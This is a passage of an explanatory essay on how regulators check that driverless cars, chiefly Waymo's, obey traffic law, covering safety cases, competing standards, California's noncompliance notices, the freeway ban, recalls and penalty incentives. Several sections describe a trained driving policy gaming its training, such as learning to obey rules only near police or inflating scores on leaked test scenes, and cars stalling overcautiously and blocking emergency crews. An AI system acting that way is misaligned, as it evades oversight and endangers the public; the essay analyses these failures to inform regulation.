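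The states therefore decide what to ask companies about traffic law. California's 2018 rules required a company seeking to deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars were designed to follow the state's vehicle code, except where breaking it would make people safer. Texas has required since 2017 that such cars be capable of obeying its traffic laws, and this requirement was already in force when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin. In 2025, Texas lawmakers added a requirement for state authorisation of commercial driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

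### "The car stops for school buses"

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is enough. People often neglect the argument. A company might report that its software recognises 99.9% of school buses in photographs. That is good evidence that the car detects buses, but the cars in Waymo's December 2025 recall had usually detected the bus and stopped, and then drove on too early.

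The claim "the car stops for school buses" is too vague to test. A better version is "Wherever the law requires it, the car stops for a school bus with active signals and stays stopped until the signals end." To support this claim, a company has to break it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Where the argument could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The software has the right rule for each road | Lawyers check the rule for every state and type of road | A state changes its law, or the map mislabels a divided road |
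| The car detects the bus and its signals | Recordings in sun, rain and darkness, and track tests with real buses | A local district's buses use a light pattern that the tests lack |
| The car stops and stays stopped | Simulations that continue until the stop arm retracts | Simulated buses don't wait as long as real ones |
| Remote workers don't release it too early | Workers answer questions about recorded buses | They concentrate harder in a test than on a long shift |
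| The next release does all of this too | Engineers repeat the tests | Someone assumes that a change can't affect school buses |
| The cars do it in traffic | The company counts every stopped bus its cars meet or pass | The records omit buses that the software failed to recognise |

The company also needs a target. Suppose it claims that its cars wrongly pass at most one stopped bus in 1,000. A car can do this because it misses the signals, because it drives on too early, or because a remote worker releases it. The total probability $p$ can't be larger than the sum of the three:

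$$p \le p_{\text{missed}} + p_{\text{early}} + p_{\text{remote}}$$

This holds even if the causes are related. The company might allow 0.4 failures per 1,000 buses for each of the first two causes and 0.2 for the third. It would then need about 7,500 tests of detection and another 7,500 of the car's decisions, all without a failure, by the earlier calculation. If a car asks a remote worker about one bus in 50, the workers can answer at most 1% of these questions wrongly. An argument that covered only the software would omit the remote workers' errors, and one such error sent the car past the bus in Austin in January.

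Even if every figure is right, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could pass one illegally every week. The company can calculate this risk, but someone else should decide whether it is acceptable.

The argument is harder to make for a trained policy, because the company has no hand-written code for the rule to offer as evidence and must argue from the tested scenes to untested ones. A policy that stops in all 7,500 scenes may have learned to stop for large yellow vehicles rather than for the stop arm. The company could check this with paired scenes that differ only in whether the arm is out.

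A company also needs evidence that its simulations are accurate. It could run the same encounter on a test track and in the simulator, and compare when the car detects the bus, where it stops and how long it waits. If the results differ, thousands more simulated stops would only repeat the simulator's error. Under the UN template, authorities judge whether a company's simulations are credible and may demand demonstrations or more tests. The company must also monitor its cars after approval and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

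### One rolling stop, three standards

A government can require driverless cars to obey every rule, to drive as well as a competent human, or to cause less harm than human drivers do. The choice affects which manoeuvres count as acceptable.

A self-driving car might roll through a stop sign at walking pace when it can see far enough down both streets to be sure the junction is empty. It would fail the first standard because the law requires a full stop. Such a roll almost never leads to a crash, so the car would pass the third standard as long as its fleet causes less harm overall than human drivers do.

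Whether a car meets the second standard depends on who counts as competent. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on an assessment for lane-keeping systems, has in mind a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. An examiner would fail a driver for a rolling stop, but many people who consider themselves careful drivers make one every day. Under the draft UN guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no single approach is presumed to be better. A company could therefore have some say in which driver its cars must match.

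A car can obey the rules and still drive carelessly. If it drives past a playground at exactly the speed limit while children are chasing a ball along the pavement, it would pass a check for speeding, but a careful driver would slow down. Careless driving is itself an offence in Britain, so a court could find that the car broke the law even though it complied with every rule its engineers encoded.

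The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on legal reform, considered three other standards. One would require a car to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. This standard would give a company a reason to choose the order of priorities that made Censi and colleagues' planner accept a harder impact to avoid blame. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

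Most traffic rules exist mainly to prevent harm, but cars can't be judged by harm alone at first, because a company can't show that its cars do no more harm than human drivers until they have driven a very long way. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Los Angeles have a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 6 million miles. To show that a new fleet is no worse, a company would need about 18 million miles without such a crash. A trial with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about 25 years to cover that distance.

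The British government rejected a numerical safety target partly for this reason. Trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. The government plans to judge behaviour before approval and publish a yearly assessment of the fleet's safety afterwards. That seems the right order, because a company can test in a few weeks whether a car stops at signs. Testing behaviour doesn't remove the need to measure harm, since a car could pass every test and still crash in situations nobody thought to include.

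Some people want a stricter behavioural standard. Several respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence considered "careful and competent" unambitious for machines that don't get tired. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that the draft principles should require cars to actively minimise risk instead of "seeking to", and that being "considerate" around vulnerable road users is too weak a duty. Industry respondents replied that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent. The government also expects that a stricter standard would delay cars that may already be safer than the average driver.

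### Who checks the company's evidence?

The obvious objection to safety cases is that companies largely assess themselves. The company chooses the scenes, runs the simulator, decides what a competent driver would do and writes the argument. It also loses money every week that approval takes. Even an honest company can produce a misleading safety case if it stops looking for faults once the tests pass.

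Under the UN texts, an authority or a designated assessor reviews the company's safety case, and the template requires regular independent audits. But the reviewers start from the company's own documents, in which a missing test is harder to notice than a failed one.

The usual reply is that no regulator has the data or the staff to test every release, and a rough calculation supports this. nuTonomy's researchers estimated that a full rulebook would contain about 200 rules. To show that a car breaks each rule less than once in 10,000 occasions, a regulator would need about 30,000 successful tests per rule, or six million in total. At ten minutes each on a test track, the tests would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people. By then the company would have replaced the software several times. Simulation would be much faster, but the regulator would probably have to use the company's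 simulator.

Regulators can't test everything, but they can choose what to test. Suppose a company has overstated the evidence for 20 of its 200 rules. A regulator that picks ten rules at random and checks them thoroughly has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 20. The company doesn't know which rules the regulator will pick, so it has a reason to state the evidence accurately for all of them.

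The regulator should also keep its test scenes secret. When Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy on most of their test sequences, its score rose far more on those than on new ones. A company that knew the regulator's scenes could get the same misleading improvement, even without intending to cheat. The regulator would also have to replace the scenes regularly, because the company learns something about them each time its software is tested.

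The lack of data is partly a political choice. The British Act lets the government make data sharing a condition of authorisation and order a company to provide information about why one of its cars broke a traffic rule. A regulator with these powers could ask for every recorded encounter with a stopped bus and check a random sample itself.

Staff are harder to find, although governments already employ people who judge driving. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers to self-driving cars. This works well for assessing ordinary driving, but less well for rare situations. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for one school bus understands the rule and will stop for the next, but a trained policy may stop for one bus and drive past another whose lights flash in a different pattern.

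A regulator could save time by fully reviewing only the releases that change something important, though the company would usually decide how to describe each change. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. A reviewer who read that description would have had no obvious reason to ask about school buses.

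## What happens when a driverless car breaks the law?

Regulators won't find every fault before approving a car, so someone has to respond when one breaks a rule in traffic. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat. Cheddar's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* explains that officers could leave a parking ticket on an empty car, but could only ticket a human for a moving violation. They reported what they called a "glitch" to Waymo and took no further action.

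California's traffic tickets had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. This makes sense if the person who gets the ticket also decides how to drive next time. A driverless car that makes an illegal U-turn will repeat it until the company changes the software, so California now sends the complaint to the company.

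### From a police notice to a permit

In 2024, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, which has allowed police to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* since 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure in its rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

An officer who sees a violation confirms that the automated driving system was engaged and writes a notice listing the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to someone from the company. If the officer didn't stop the car, copies go to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

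The company must forward every notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A company that misses these deadlines can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). After receiving a notice, the DMV reviews the incident and can ask for video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands. An engineer could often use these to tell whether the car missed a sign or detected it and drove on.

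The notice carries no fine, but the DMV decides what the company has to correct and can restrict its permit in the meantime. It can limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road, the weather or the hours, or require a human in the car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally with 30 days' written notice but immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, which doesn't delay an immediate sanction.

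A notice is only an allegation. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024).

No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public, so it is unclear how often police use them or what happened after they were issued. The DMV's most severe action so far against Waymo's freeway driving doesn't seem to have depended on the notices.

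### Off the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

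The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that its cars had injured nobody and hit nothing on Route 101. But a regulator that waits for a collision before acting risks letting a car hit a worker.

The repetition probably mattered more than either incident alone. Waymo stopped its freeway trips after the closed-lane incidents in May and resumed them in July with the updated software. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV pointed out that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures.

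Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with the eleven entries Waymo itself counted that autumn, unless its cars also drove correctly past tens of thousands of closures.

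To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual situations on the road. The DMV's rules require the agency to lift the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the problem is solved. The rules don't specify how much data is enough. Even if the cars handled 300 road closures without a mistake, their true error rate could still be about 1%.

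Waymo can collect some of this evidence because it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But when a specialist brakes early, engineers can't see what the car would have done, so they would have to replay those moments in simulation. They should also test the car on closures that look different from the ones in May and November, because the June update presumably worked on the closures they had in mind when they wrote it.

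### What can the federal government do?

NHTSA investigates defects that affect a whole model or fleet, rather than ticketing individual cars, and orders a recall if necessary. Usually the company recalls its vehicles first, because federal law requires it to report and repair any safety defect it finds. If the repair doesn't seem to have worked, the agency can open a recall query, as it did over the school buses.

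In May 2024, the agency began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of possible traffic violations or other unexpected behaviour, including 17 collisions. It closed the case after Waymo updated its software, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Within about two years, Waymo had recalled its cars because of problems with how they handled school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes. This process can fix faults one at a time, but closing an investigation doesn't certify that the cars obey the law.

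A software recall also usually involves less than the word "recall" suggests. A carmaker that recalls faulty airbags has to pay mechanics to replace them, whereas cars with recalled driving software normally stay in service and receive the update wirelessly. Writing the update may be expensive, but installing it on 4,000 cars costs little more than installing it on one. The pressure on the company comes mainly from publicity, the possibility of a recall query and what state authorities do with the information.

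California's DMV can immediately suspend any car that is subject to an open federal recall of its automated driving system. Waymo filed its November recall over closed lanes before it had a remedy, so the DMV could probably have taken all the recalled cars in California off the road, including those on city streets.

This power gives companies a reason to put off deciding that a fault is a defect, because a company that files a recall before it has a repair risks a suspension, while one that installs the repair first does not. Waymo decided on its school-bus recall two weeks after every car had the new software, though nothing in the record shows that it waited for this reason. The DMV could weaken this incentive by promising to treat early filings leniently.

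NHTSA also uses informal pressure, such as a letter it wrote on 8 July 2026. A bill by Representative Mullin would back the letter with deadlines and civil penalties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Without the bill, a company that ignores the letter mainly risks its reputation.

### Who is liable?

Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the car's operator under traffic law, even when not in the car. Police in Texas can therefore ticket a robotaxi, as can police in Arizona, and the officer chooses between a ticket and a warning, as with a human driver (Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*). A fine goes directly to the company, whereas a notice in California has no financial effect unless the DMV acts on it.

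Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car must make sure that it continues to drive safely and legally. A person on board who is meant to take over when asked generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car has no such person, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The authorities can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or withdraw the authorisation.

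This arrangement suits learned violations because nobody has to prove that a person meant to break the rule or was careless at that moment, but it is still untested.

In Britain, someone hurt by a car that was driving itself can claim compensation from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. In California, an injured person can sue whether or not the police issued a notice.

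### When is a fault worth fixing?

A company faces the same inequality as a policy in training. Leaving a fault in the software pays if

$$b > pP$$

where $b$ is now the money the company saves, $p$ is the probability of a penalty and $P$ is what the penalty costs.

Parking tickets show how weak a deterrent a small $P$ can be. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, for a total of $957,008, or about $115 each (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). Suppose an illegal stop saves the company $2 because the passenger gets out sooner and the car is free for its next trip. If one such stop in 100 leads to a ticket, the average cost per illegal stop is $1.15, so the company still saves money by stopping illegally.

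Tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. The fleet also grew, so the increase doesn't prove that the fines had no effect. In Austin, where Waymo has far fewer cars, 64 of 83 parking citations were for tow-away zones (Digital Trends, *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*). This suggests one weakness in how the software chooses where to stop, which the company could fix for every car at once. Waymo says it pays its fines like any other driver and contests those it considers wrong (Dnistran, *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*).

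A more serious fault might cost $2 million to repair. If it causes 200 violations a year and police ticket one in ten at $500 each, the fines come to $10,000 a year. Each fine would have to be $100,000 for the repair to pay for itself within a year.

The risk of a restriction on the whole fleet can justify the repair. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. Suppose a fifth of them use freeways and the company loses $10 on each one it can't offer. A freeway ban would then cost $1 million a week, or $26 million over half a year. The repair pays for itself if the chance of such a ban is above about 8%.

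Koopman argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on a pattern. The value of a notice therefore depends on whether the company expects the DMV to use it.

This makes a restriction a powerful but uneven incentive. If the DMV acts only after many incidents, the company has little reason to prevent them until it gets close to the limit. A fine gives it a weak incentive from the first violation. Using both would make sense, with a fine that rises each time the same fault recurs.

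The freeway order also shows the limits of incentives. Losing its freeway trips in May gave Waymo a strong financial reason to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but they went in again. Waymo may have returned too early, or its engineers may have believed they had solved the problem. A larger penalty doesn't help a company that can't find the fault, but a ban at least keeps its cars away from the workers while it looks.

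### Fewer notices without better driving

A company can also reduce its penalties without making its cars obey the law more often. The crudest way would be to throw away notices, since after a traffic stop the DMV receives them only through the company. But the company would risk its permit, and the DMV can also demand information after a public complaint or an online video.

A less obvious gap is in what counts as a failure. Companies testing cars in California used to report every time the self-driving mode switched off. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine precautions and revealed little about safety. Companies now report only the times a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

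Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to roll through a stop sign. If the driving policy learned the rolling stop in training, nothing has broken, so the company could argue that this isn't a malfunction and not report it to the DMV. The narrower reports may well be better for finding broken sensors, but they could miss the violations that come from training. The DMV could close this gap by also requiring a report whenever a test driver takes over to prevent a traffic violation.

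A company might also make its cars too cautious. If police issue notices mainly for moving violations, a car can best avoid them by stopping whenever it is unsure, just as a policy with an enormous penalty for violations does best by staying parked. But stopped cars can block traffic and emergency crews. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights while they waited for confirmation from remote workers. At the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, shuttle buses got stuck in the same jam, and some of the robotaxis took three to four hours to remove (CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*). DeGeurin reports that as many as five Waymos in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting.

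Notices didn't cause the December jam, because they did not exist yet, and they had been available for only three days before the fireworks. California has also added some offsetting rules. Companies must report immobilised cars every quarter, answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their fleets away from an emergency within two minutes of a request. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants the state to also make companies prove in tests that their cars can cope with large public events.

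Companies may also concentrate on the violations that police spot. An illegal U-turn in front of a patrol car is easy to see, but an officer at the roadside can hardly judge whether a robotaxi is following a few metres too closely. A company with limited staff has more reason to fix the U-turn, even if the short gap is more dangerous. Using notices as the main source of penalties in training would be worse. The policy would then lose reward only where an officer had been watching, and it might learn to obey the rule only near police cars.

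A restriction can also shift risk. Without freeways, trips take different routes and may become longer and more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The cars then drive more miles on city streets, at lower speeds but among more pedestrians and cyclists. The DMV should consider this shift when deciding how broad a restriction to impose and how long to keep it, though it isn't a good reason to let the cars back into closed lanes.

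### Is a notice enough?

The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, object that police can fine or even charge a human for a violation, while a company only receives a notice. Critics of the bill also complained that it didn't say what would happen to a company after a notice, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. The DMV's rules have since answered the second complaint, at least on paper. State Senator Dave Cortese still doubts that the rules will change much in the short term and has proposed limiting how many cars one remote worker may monitor (CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*).

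The industry's main association praised the DMV's rules as a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment but did not comment on the notices. Waymo says regulators already supervise it closely and that its system is designed to respect the rules of the road. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a low crash rate does not excuse a violation cited in a notice, just as a clean crash record does not excuse a person who ran a red light.

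The Teamsters are right that the treatment is unequal, but equal treatment is hard to define. In California, a driver who collects four points in a year can lose their licence, and most moving violations count for one point. A fleet that shared one licence could lose it within days, even if it broke far fewer rules per mile than people do. Scaling the limit by distance would make it too lenient. In autumn 2025, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, as much as 8,700 people who each drive 12,000 miles a year. At four points per person, it could collect nearly 35,000 points a year before losing its licence.

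Neither version works, because the points system is meant to pick out the few bad drivers among many. When all the cars in a fleet run the same software release, they are in effect the same driver. Counting notices by type of violation and software release is more useful, and so is restricting the cars in the situations where a fault recurs, as the DMV eventually did on freeways. The DMV already receives the notices and each company's mileage, and it can ask for the software version. If it published all three together, outsiders could check whether a repair had worked without waiting for the next recall.
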